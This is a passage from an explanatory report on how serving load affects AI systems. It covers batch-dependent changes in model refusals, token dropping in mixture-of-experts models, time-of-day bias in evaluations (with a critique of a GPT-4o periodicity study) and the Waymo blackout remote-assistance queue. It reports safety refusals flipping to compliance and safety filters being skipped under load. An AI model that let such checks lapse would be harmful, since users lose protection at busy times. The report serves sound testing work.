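| Initial test, after correcting the scorer | 26 | 18 |
| Wider test, 15 models | 81 | 159 |
| Neighbour test | 28 | 3 |

A split at least as uneven as 26 to 18 would occur by chance about three times in ten. In the wider test, models switched from complying to refusing about twice as often as the reverse.

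The neighbour test is the most worrying because 28 of its 31 changes made the answer less safe. However, Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1 percent of cases. The test found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate from the initial test. It is therefore weak evidence for or against a danger from particular neighbours.

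For the software test, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed in the initial test, using the same type of processor. With standard vLLM, 22 of the 55 labels changed again. With batch invariance switched on, no labels or text changed. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 changes. It does not show that batch-invariant code is safer, because such code would repeat an unsafe answer as consistently as a refusal.

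The study's only author was also the only person to check the 63 cases. The three models in the initial and software tests had between one and three billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind major chatbots. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on larger models. The maths test by Xin and colleagues includes a model with 70 billion parameters but no safety questions.

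The two studies show that changing the batch can change a model's answer and, occasionally, whether it refuses. Neither study establishes that larger batches make answers worse or less safe.

### Experts with limited capacity

In a mixture-of-experts model, one request can also affect another by reducing how much computation the model does, which can make answers worse. Many of the model's parameters belong to separate groups called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. This design saves computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026).

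The router can send far more tokens to some experts than to others. The rest then have to wait for the busiest one. To limit the delay, an operator can give each expert a maximum number of tokens:

capacity = capacity factor × (tokens in the batch × experts per token / number of experts)

The part in brackets is the average number of tokens per expert. Suppose a batch has 800 tokens and the router sends each token to 8 of 64 experts. The average is 100, so a capacity factor of 1.5 lets each expert take 150. If 700 tokens choose the same expert, 550 of them are over the limit. This imbalance is realistic, because *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert that received more than seven times the average.

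*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) explains that when an expert receives more tokens than it can process, the software may send the extra tokens to the next-best expert, or pass them to the next layer of the model without the first expert's processing. If the software keeps the tokens that come first in the batch, one person's request can lose part of its processing because another person's request came earlier in the batch.

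Dropping tokens can lower a model's scores considerably. The model that He and colleagues tested averaged 64.0 on eight benchmarks with no limit on each expert's capacity. Dropping the later tokens reduced the average to 60.8 when capacity was twice the average load, and to 55.1 when it was 1.5 times the average load. Dropping the tokens that the router had matched least strongly to the expert gave scores of 64.0 and 63.1 at the same two limits.

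This formula raises each expert's capacity along with the batch size, so a busier server does not necessarily drop more tokens. The number dropped depends on how unevenly the tokens are distributed among the experts. Thousands of people asking about the same news event might overload the same few experts, whereas an equally large but more varied batch might not. If the capacity is instead a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch makes dropping more likely.

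Xin and colleagues assume that, apart from rounding, each output depends only on its own input. This is false when requests share a capacity limit, because one request can then affect another's output. Batch-invariant arithmetic removes only the rounding differences, so it would not solve this problem.

### Whether current systems still drop tokens

Most documented systems for large models do not drop tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model drops none in training or in use. DeepSeek instead keeps extra copies of the busiest experts. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* describes a deployment with 256 experts on 320 processors, where the spare processors hold the copies and the software can update their placement about every ten minutes. *DeepSeek-V4* says its serving system is largely the same. It also promises batch invariance, which would be hard to maintain if tokens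 from different users competed for places in the same expert.

Dropping tokens is still an option, however. AWS Neuron's *Deep dive*, a guide to running these models on Amazon's AI chips that was updated in December 2025, offers both methods but recommends processing every token. It lists GPT-OSS and Llama 4 among the models that do so. It lists DeepSeek-V3 as one that drops tokens, which contradicts DeepSeek's own report.

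Some researchers want to bring back limits on how many tokens each expert can process, because they save time. He et al. made the expert layers of one model 30 percent faster for a 0.9 percent loss in performance. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) describes a system for Apple chips that drops about 10 to 20 percent of tokens and loses about 1 percent in accuracy. Apple's chips are in personal devices, so the competing tokens would usually come from the same person.

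Requests can also change which experts process each other's tokens even when no tokens are dropped. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), each token keeps its few best experts and may add others that the batch is already using, which reduces the number of experts the processor has to load. *BASE* (2026) also chooses experts based on the whole batch. There is no public evidence that a major chatbot uses these research methods. But users of a closed model generally cannot find out how it assigns tokens to experts, so the operator has to do the testing.

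### Testing at the batch sizes used in service

The earlier test for a skipped safety filter, which compares refusals on an idle server with refusals at peak load, also works here. The tester adds ordinary questions with known answers and sends each request on its own in the idle run. In the busy run, the tester adds enough other traffic to fill the batches to the sizes they reach when the service is busiest. The model, processors and software have to be the same as in service, because all of them can affect the order of addition. The server should also record the size of each batch, so the tester knows which requests ran together.

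If the two answers to a question are identical, nobody has to read them. From the remaining pairs, a scorer can pick out those whose label appears to have changed, and people can check them by hand. Without the check by hand, the problem would have looked about three times as common as it was in Kadadekar's initial test. It is better to have at least two reviewers who do not know which answer came from the busy server. They should also read some of the pairs the scorer left out, in case it missed a real change.

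The test has to be large. If 0.16 percent of refusal decisions really change, the chance of seeing no change in n prompts is

(1 − 0.0016)ⁿ

If the rate of changes is 0.16 percent, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 20 percent chance of finding none. The tester needs about 1,900 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Finding out whether the changes make the model less safe takes more prompts. Even if every change is in the same direction, the tester needs six of them before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, since six coin tosses all match about 3 percent of the time. Getting six changes takes about 3,750 prompts. Choosing requests that the model only narrowly refuses would reduce that number, as the higher rates in Kadadekar's smaller repeat suggest, but the result would overstate the rate for ordinary traffic.

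If some answers change, the tester can repeat those cases with batch invariance switched on. Rounding probably caused any changes that disappear, while those that remain point to another cause, such as a limit on expert capacity.

A test at temperature zero cannot find every unsafe answer. A model that complies with a dangerous request once in 100 attempts at ordinary settings may refuse it every time at temperature zero. Joshi and colleagues argue that a single repeatable answer hides such rare failures, and they conclude that identical outputs should not be the main goal. Tests can be both varied and repeatable, because vLLM can combine batch invariance with random sampling from a fixed seed, a number that determines the random choices. A tester can collect 100 varied answers to each request by using 100 seeds, then repeat exactly the same test after the next software update.

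Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Kadadekar recommends testing it before batch size because its effects on safety were much larger in related tests.

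## GPT-4o measured every three hours: how the time of a test biases its result

Testing a server when it is idle and again when it is busy gives two failure rates. To estimate how often users meet a failure, a tester has to weight each rate by the share of requests that arrive at those times. A test run only at quiet times can be wrong by a factor of ten. This follows from arithmetic alone, but it is much less certain that AI models give worse answers at busy times. A three-month study of OpenAI's GPT-4o reported that the quality of its answers rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, but the study's own figures make it unlikely that the effect is as large as reported.

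### Counting hours and counting requests

Suppose a service has 20 quiet hours and four peak hours a day.

| | Hours a day | Requests per hour | Failure rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 | 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 20 |
| Peak | 4 | 6,000 | 2 percent | 480 |

Of the day's 44,000 requests, 500 fail, so the request-weighted failure rate (failed requests divided by all requests) is 1.14 percent. A test in a quiet hour finds a rate of 0.1 percent. A test spread evenly over the day finds 0.42 percent, the average of the 24 hourly rates. That is still far too low, because it gives a quiet hour the same weight as a peak hour with six times as many requests.

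In general, if n is the number of requests in an hour and p is the probability that each of them fails,

request-weighted rate = sum(n × p) / sum(n)

Dividing the top and bottom by the number of hours turns both sums into averages. The average of a product equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. This gives

request-weighted rate = mean(p) + cov(n, p) / mean(n)

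In the example, the covariance is 13.2 and the mean number of requests is 1,833 an hour, so the last term is 0.72 percentage points. Adding it to 0.42% gives 1.14%. If the failure rate never changed, the covariance would be zero and a test could run at any hour without biasing the result. If failures were more common at night, for instance because of maintenance, the covariance would be negative and the evenly spread test would make the service look worse than it is.

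Running more trials at quiet times does not help. A tester who sends 10,000 requests during quiet hours can expect a result of 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. Sending a million requests shrinks the margin to about 0.006 points. Both ranges exclude the true rate of 1.14 percent, and the larger test is arguably worse because it looks more precise.

### Sampling by hour and reweighting

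The remedy is stratified sampling. The tester measures the failure rate separately in each hour, multiplies it by that hour's share of real requests, and adds up the results. Any division of the test requests among the hours then gives the right answer on average, as long as every hour gets some. But some divisions are more precise than others. With 12,000 test requests in the example:

| Division of the test requests | Number sent in peak hours | Standard error |
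|---|---|---|
| The same number every hour | 2,000 | 0.17 points |
| In proportion to real traffic | about 6,500 | 0.10 points |
| The most precise division | about 10,100 | 0.08 points |

The result is most precise when more of the tests run in hours with many requests and in hours where the outcome is hard to predict, so the tester needs a rough idea of the failure rates beforehand. Dividing the tests in proportion to traffic is simpler and nearly as good, and the results need no reweighting because busy hours already contribute more tests.

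Test requests add load. Sending 10,100 extra requests in four peak hours would raise this small service's peak traffic by 42 percent and would probably raise its failure rate too. Spreading the same test over 40 days would raise peak traffic by about 1 percent.

The weights have to come from real traffic, which varies by hour, by day of the week and from month to month. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, found that requests were fewest between about 6 and 8 a.m. and most frequent between 3 and 4 p.m. The number of active users also rose between 9 and 11 p.m. without a matching rise in requests, so weighting by users instead of requests would make the late evening count for more. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that traffic was heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings, in UTC, and that daily volume peaked in late summer and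 autumn 2025 before declining into early 2026. Last year's weights may therefore give the wrong total even if the hourly rates are correct.

### Ten answers every three hours

The formula needs a failure rate for each hour. An operator can count crashes and timeouts from its records, but checking whether answers get worse requires asking the same question repeatedly. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) did this in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they used OpenAI's API to ask a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours.

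The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, contains four statements about how long two batteries can power two bulbs, depending on how they are connected. Only one statement is correct, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly. Tschisgale and Wulff chose a question that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and they left the model's deliberate randomness on. The 6,930 answers had a mean score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260.

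The researchers averaged each group of ten answers and looked for rhythms in the averages with Fourier analysis, which measures how much of the variance in a series matches regular waves of different frequencies. Some waves will match by chance, so they also shuffled the averages into random order 1,000 times, which destroys any real rhythm. They kept a frequency if it was stronger in the real series than in 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

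Six frequencies passed. Tschisgale and Wulff calculate that these account for 20.3 percent of the variance in the averages, and that the six waves together move the score over a range of 0.139, about 14 percent of the scale. They interpret the pattern as a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that server load could explain the pattern. People use chatbots more during working hours, and a provider under heavy load might save computation by shortening prompts or sending requests to a quantised version of the model. The average score was highest on Wednesdays at 9 a.m. in Germany (3 a.m. in New York), and scores were generally lower between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. in Germany (afternoon and evening in New York). But Tschisgale and Wulff did not measure load and call this reasoning speculative. They also note that a fixed version of GPT-4o may well run on its own machines.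 Anthropic has denied that it lowers Claude's quality in response to demand. Higher load can also change answers by changing the batch size, without any decision by the provider, though tests have not shown that this makes answers worse.

### How much of the pattern chance could produce

The calculations that follow are not in the paper, but anyone can repeat them from its published figures.

The analysis covered about 88 frequencies and applied the 5 percent threshold to each separately. A series with no rhythm should therefore produce about four "significant" waves, and if the frequencies were independent, about one such series in four would produce six or more. The weakest of the six waves accounts for 3 percent of the variance, so four waves that passed by chance would seem to explain at least 12 percent.

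A stricter method records the strongest wave at any frequency in each shuffled series, and requires a wave in the real data to be stronger than 95 percent of those. For an analysis of this kind, that threshold would be roughly 5 percent of the variance. The strongest of the six waves reached 3.9 percent.

The spread of the scores gives a second check, which does not involve frequencies at all. Suppose GPT-4o's underlying performance never changed. The average of ten answers would still vary by chance, with a variance of

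0.260² / 10 = 0.00676

The averages in the study had a standard deviation of 0.0829, or a variance of 0.00687. Chance in the individual answers accounts for about 98 percent of that variance, leaving about 2 percent for all change over time, regular or not. Because this estimate rests on only about 700 averages, the true share from change over time could be anywhere from zero to roughly 13 percent, but 20 percent is very unlikely. The model's underlying score probably varied by about 0.01 around its mean, and by no more than about 0.03.

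The paper also seems to double the waves' variance. The variance of a sine wave is half the square of its amplitude (the height of its peak above the middle), but the paper uses the full square. With the amplitudes it lists, the six waves would account for about 10 percent of the variance, not the reported 20.3 percent. Either the amplitudes are too low or the reported percentage is twice what it should be.

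The gap between the best and worst times of the week is weak evidence that the time of a test affects its result. A week has 56 three-hour slots, and the study collected about 125 answers in each. With so few answers per slot, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.11 between the highest and lowest slot averages.

### Whether the waves fit a daily rhythm

If the strength of a daily rhythm varies over a weekly cycle, Fourier analysis should show a 24-hour wave with neighbours at 28 and 21 hours. The weekly cycle repeats 1/7 of a time per day, so the neighbours repeat 1 − 1/7 and 1 + 1/7 times per day. A daily rhythm that is not a sine wave also has 12-hour and 8-hour parts, each with its own neighbours.

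| Wave found | Share of variance, as the paper counts it | Nearest predicted wave |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 3.7 percent | 7 days |
| 5.5 days | 3.1 percent | 7 days |
| 30.9 hours | 3.3 percent | 28.0 hours |
| 21.0 hours | 3.9 percent | 21.0 hours |
| 9.6 hours | 3.3 percent | 8.4 hours |
| 8.6 hours | 3.0 percent | 8.4 hours |

The 7.3-day and 21.0-hour waves fit well, and the 5.5-day wave could be a blurred part of the weekly one. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that blurring also explains the gap between 30.9 and 28.0 hours. But those two periods are nearly two frequency steps apart in the analysis, and a real 28-hour wave would have been strongest at the nearest step.

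The 9.6-hour wave does not match anything in the table. The paper links it to the neighbours of the 12-hour wave and gives their periods as 10.6 and 9.2 hours. This looks like an arithmetic error, since 24 / (2 − 1/7) is 12.9 and 24 / (2 + 1/7) is 11.2. Adding faster parts of the weekly cycle would give a predicted wave close to 9.6 hours, but also one close to every other period, so a match would mean very little.

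The 24-hour wave itself is missing. Tschisgale and Wulff explain that the daily pattern may differ so much between days that it does not add up to one regular cycle. That is possible, but only if the pattern reverses on some days, so that the model does better at the hours when it usually does worse. If the rhythm were merely weaker at weekends, the 24-hour wave would be at least as strong as either neighbouring wave. In the two traffic studies, demand falls overnight and shows no such reversal. The Sunday scores are also hard to reconcile with load as the cause, because they were about as low as Monday's, although traffic is usually lighter at weekends.

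The quality of GPT-4o's answers may still have varied with the time of day. This method would have had trouble distinguishing a real rhythm of a point or two on a 100-point scale from chance.

### A better test of the same idea

Tschisgale and Wulff propose the right controls for testing whether load causes the rhythm. If it does, the rhythm should be weak or absent in a model that researchers run on their own computers with no other users. It should also differ between providers, which manage load in different ways. They also call for tests on other kinds of task and more frequent measurements. No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

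The study's data and code are public, so someone could now use traffic data to sort the hours into busy and quiet, without looking at the scores, and then compare the two groups once. With about 3,465 answers in each group, this simpler check would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.018. It would also avoid having 88 separate chances to find something. Future studies could record how long each answer takes, which gives an outside tester a rough indication of load.

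Tschisgale and Wulff also advise other researchers to measure a model every hour for at least a full week, collecting ten or more answers each time, for a total of at least 1,680. This is sensible even if the rhythm they found turns out to be chance, because it protects against any bias from the time of day. But an average of these answers counts every hour equally. To estimate what users experience, a researcher still has to weight each hour by its traffic.

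### Other measurements of hosted models

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered the same questions through their APIs and through the chat pages that most people use. The study addressed a different question from the GPT-4o study and collected about seven times as many timed answers. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs on average, so results from a test like the GPT-4o one may not apply to chat users, regardless of the time of day.

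As a check on their method, they also tested whether the time of day predicted which of 50,173 answers were correct. Across seven systems, the hour explained at most 0.11 percent of the variance, and the day of the week at most 0.04 percent. The 20.3 percent figure describes averages of ten answers, so it is not directly comparable with these. Among single answers, where chance plays a much larger part, the six GPT-4o waves would account for about 2.1 percent of the variance, which is still nearly 20 times the largest figure for the hour of day.

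A small share of variance can still reflect a difference that matters. The variance of a score that is either right or wrong is at most 0.25, and 0.11 percent of that corresponds to a standard deviation between hours of up to 1.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different times, but they often collected all the answers for one set of questions within a day or two. For three of the systems, they ran one whole benchmark on a single Sunday, so those results don't cover weekdays. The check also averaged each hour over all the days, so it could miss a daily pattern that reverses during the week. It is good evidence against a large, regular fall in accuracy at busy hours, but weak evidence about a small one.

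*Agents of Discovery* (2025) comes closer to comparing load with quality. It repeated one task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. Answers arrived faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the API, while average scores stayed about the same. But the averages left out failed runs, including five on the Monday and four on the Wednesday. The researchers considered that normal variation, and it is hard to say more from five days. If heavy load made some runs fail, leaving them out would hide that effect.

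Regular monitoring could settle the matter if its schedule and analysis suit the purpose. *GardenBench* (2026) costs less than $50 to run, so researchers can repeat it every day. They ask each question at the same time each day, which can reveal differences between weekdays but not between hours. The hourly queries in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* produced more than 1.7 million responses from 189 hosted models in just over four months. But the method compares sets of 24 responses that each cover a full day, so it misses any rhythm that repeats daily. Sorting the responses by hour might reveal one. Nearly all of the changes the method detected were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. A few changes like these during a three-month study could look like a slow rhythm.

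One user's records suggest that load affects how much a model reasons. Stella Laurenzo used the same Claude Code sessions that showed the decline in early 2026 to estimate the length of Claude's hidden reasoning at different hours. The estimates were lowest at 5 and 7 p.m. Pacific time and several times higher at 1 a.m. Laurenzo took this as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load. However, there were few samples at 1 a.m., the lengths were estimated from indirect data, and Laurenzo may have been doing different work at night than in the early evening. Anthropic did not discuss the hourly pattern in its account of the decline.

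### When a late answer counts as a wrong one

There is much better evidence that load makes answers late. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested a model that had to answer in time for a decision, either quickly or after reasoning for longer. About 79 percent of the reasoned answers were valid and on time with eight requests in progress at once, but only 1.4 percent were with 56. Almost none of the answers were invalid at either load, so a test that checked only their content would have missed the problem. The quick answers always arrived in time, although their average delay rose from 2.6 to 14 seconds.

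Slow replies can also lower the scores of AI agents, because an agent with a time limit then completes fewer steps. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that agents' pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the API's response times changed with traffic and incidents. Anthropic had not measured the size of this effect. It recommends running such tests at several times of day and on several days, and notes that a company can reserve machines for testing its own models, which outside testers cannot easily do.

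A tester needs many runs at each time of day to tell whether a difference of a few percentage points comes from the time of day. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose.

When late responses count as failures, testing at quiet times can greatly understate the failure rate. Suppose the service with 20 quiet hours and four peak hours had the on-time rates from *Late but Valuable*, 79 percent when quiet and 1.4 percent at peak. A test in a quiet hour would measure a 21 percent failure rate, while 63 percent of users' requests over the whole day would fail.

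## Waymo, December 2025: a blackout that overwhelmed the people behind the cars

Some AI systems depend on answers from people, and those answers can also come too late at peak load. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the city. The cars can cross a dark intersection on their own, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe. That evening they sent more requests than the workers could answer promptly, and some cars stood in the road while they waited.

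### What happened on the streets

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) added that 829 of its cars were in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. A car that has sent a request waits until a worker answers.

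For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo did not explain in the filing why the surge came then. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., sped up efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots, and resumed service in most areas the next day.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car, totaling at least 53 hours. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing in March 2026, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long they waited. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*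 (2026) reports that in January the company declined to give the regulator even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets.

The city's transport agency found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car blocked its way.

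Other Waymo teams besides remote assistance also had queues. Emergency dispatchers, who were handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual, called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The calls came only about once every ten minutes on average, so two people reserved for the dispatchers could probably have answered nearly all of them immediately. TTNews reports that a passenger in a stopped car gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked.

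### How the queue grows

Such a queue can build up quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, or 80 in total. If a blackout produces 200 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 120 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 minutes (1,200 / 80).

This assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, as they might on a public website. But a stopped car does not reach another dark signal, so it sends no new requests. A backlog of 1,200 would need 1,200 stopped cars, more than Waymo had in the area. With a fixed number of cars, the queue levels off once enough of them are standing still. Suppose there are 800 cars, and each drives for an average of four minutes between requests. They send 200 a minute at first. The queue stops growing when the cars that are still moving send only as many requests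 as the workers can answer:

(800 − cars waiting) / 4 = 80

At that point 480 cars are waiting, each for about six minutes. The queue reaches most of that length in the first ten minutes.

| Situation | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cars and 40 workers | 480 | 6 minutes |
| Twice as many workers | 160 | 1 minute |
| Half as many cars | 80 | 1 minute |
| Each car sends requests half as often | 160 | 2 minutes |
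| Each car sends requests a third as often | few | short |

Real streets make this worse, because stopped cars block each other. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, cites pictures of robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. If a worker answers the fourth car in a line of five, that car still can't move. By the time the road clears, the answer may be out of date and the car may have to send another request. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of workers alone would.

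### Why ordinary days gave no warning

Suppose that on an ordinary day each of the 800 cars sends one request an hour. That is about 13 a minute, which keeps the 40 workers busy 17 percent of the time. At that rate, they could support 4,800 cars before requests exceeded their capacity. In the citywide blackout, they could support only 320.

The two figures differ so much because requests on an ordinary day are mostly independent. One car meets a badly parked lorry, and another meets a police officer directing traffic. The blackout gave hundreds of cars the same reason to send a request at the same time. Collecting more data from ordinary days would not have revealed this. Even if the records included a blackout, six hours at 200 requests a minute would raise the average for the year by only about 1 percent.

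Smaller outages were also a poor guide to a large one. Waymo wrote that its confirmation rule had worked well in the smaller ones. In the invented example, a local blackout that affects 80 of the 800 cars produces 20 requests a minute, and the other 720 cars send 12. The total of 32 requests a minute is well within the workers' capacity of 80 a minute.

There had been an earlier warning about the hotline. SFMTA writes that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

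Driverless cars had stopped in the city before. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders, days after the regulator let the company expand to a round-the-clock commercial service. The California Assembly Transportation Committee says the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. In the hypothetical blackout, halving the fleet reduces the wait from six minutes to one.

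Hiring more workers would not help if the cars could not reach them. Smith points out that if the blackout had cut all wireless communication, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote assistance.

### Whether Waymo should have been ready

Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge and told the regulator that it raised no safety or reliability issues for the state's current rulemaking. By then the company had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out so cars there would send fewer requests.

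Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", Smart Cities Dive reports. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune, that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. The company could not help so many cars at once, which he called an "operational management failure". He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

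Koopman is probably right that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. In the invented example, more than half of the cars have stopped within ten minutes, while Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to suspend service. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that Waymo did not want to cancel trips in progress. A suspension takes time to work, because cars on the road still have to cross dark intersections to get back to a depot. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. A company that waits for the queue to grow before suspending service therefore acts too late. The blackout itself, which began around 1 p.m., was an earlier signal.

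Smith criticizes the design for treating each car as independent. Cars that are each being cautious can still block a street, because nobody has decided which should move first. The new regional marking is a step towards treating the cars as one system, but it addresses only the number of requests, not the order in which workers answer them.

### What a confirmation is worth

In the table, reducing the requests to a third removes the lasting queue without any new staff. Waymo's change may cut requests further. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

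But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and the change removes this check when streets are especially disorderly. How much safety is lost depends on how often a worker would have stopped a car from doing something dangerous, which the public cannot tell. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars.

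Waymo could estimate the loss from its own records by comparing what each car was about to do with the worker's answer, but it would need many records. Even if workers had approved the car's plan in all of 1,000 past requests, the true share of unsafe plans could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or about 21 in 7,000 uncertain crossings.

Workers also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waiting for a confirmation can also be dangerous, as the delayed ambulance showed. Dropping most confirmations in a blackout may well be the safer choice, but Waymo has not published the evidence.

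One compromise is to keep confirmations only for the hardest cases, such as a crossing where something blocks the car's view. Dropping them whenever the queue gets long would be riskier, because the check would disappear at the busiest times, as it does when a chatbot skips its safety filter under heavy load.

Any AI system that refers doubtful cases to people has the same limit. A bank may have enough staff to review the transactions its software usually flags, until a new kind of fraud or a faulty update causes the software to flag thousands in an hour. Reviewers who hurry to keep up may also miss more fraud.

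### Testing the whole fleet

Testing one car at one dark intersection would not have exposed the problem, because the car would have received its answer promptly. The test has to include the whole fleet and the number of workers normally on duty. Testers could run the driving software for every car in a simulated city, switch off the traffic signals in a third of it, and send the resulting requests to that many workers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, so the simulation also has to include requests from other cities. Real cars still need help during a drill, so testers would have to use off-duty workers or a model of how quickly workers answer.

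They also have to define what a car does when it gets no answer. On 20 December the cars waited. Smith says a system that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, which still relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which does not. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they cannot communicate with a worker in time. The rule could require a car to leave the traffic lane after 30 seconds without an answer. The simulation would then show whether hundreds of cars can find somewhere to stop.

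Testers can find the largest fleet that the workers can support in a blackout by adding cars until too many are blocking traffic for more than, say, two minutes. To answer Koopman's question about an earthquake, testers would repeat the test with roads closed and the mobile network slow or dead. The test also needs to include the hotline, with calls arriving at the rate that a disaster would produce.

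### What Waymo and the regulators have done since

Neither Waymo nor a regulator appears to have adopted such a test by early December 2026, though the idea predates the blackout. An October 2025 paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley, and quoted by Smart Cities Dive, proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. In February 2026, San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road.

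KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo promised at the March hearing to always keep a line of communication open during large events. The company would not disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars or say when it would have more capacity.

The state has mostly set performance targets. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The DMV can also limit fleet size. These rules address failures from the blackout, but a company could meet both time limits on every ordinary day and still miss them in the next disaster.

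The California Public Utilities Commission relied on written plans. In May it asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and procedures. Commission staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection outside the scope of the review and left road safety to the DMV.

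A new California law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when driverless cars block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. Its requirements for remote and local support take effect in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A June version of the bill required at least one remote worker for every five cars, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that an earlier ratio of one to three ignored how often cars need help.

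In the invented example, one worker for every five cars means 160 workers. Handling the blackout takes at least 100, but there is work for only about seven on an ordinary day. A company could instead train other employees to help in an emergency, if they can start within minutes. A fleet-level test would show how many of them the company needs and whether they can start in time.

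## Injecting faults into AI agents

A simulated blackout for a robotaxi fleet would be a form of fault injection, like the tests OpenAI promised after its 2024 outage. Researchers now also inject faults into the tools AI agents use, such as calendars and payment services. An agent can decide for itself whether to repeat a failed call, and if the tool is already busy, repeated calls can do more damage than the original fault.

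### How Netflix tests its live service

Chaos engineering is planned fault injection in a live or realistic system, to test a stated expectation about its behaviour. The streaming company Netflix helped to establish the practice, which Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, describe in four steps:

1. Choose a measurement that shows whether the service is working normally. Netflix counts how many users start a video each second.
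2. Predict that the fault will not change this measurement.
3. Inject a realistic fault, such as a crashed server, for one group of users but not for a control group.
4. Compare the groups and look for evidence against the prediction.

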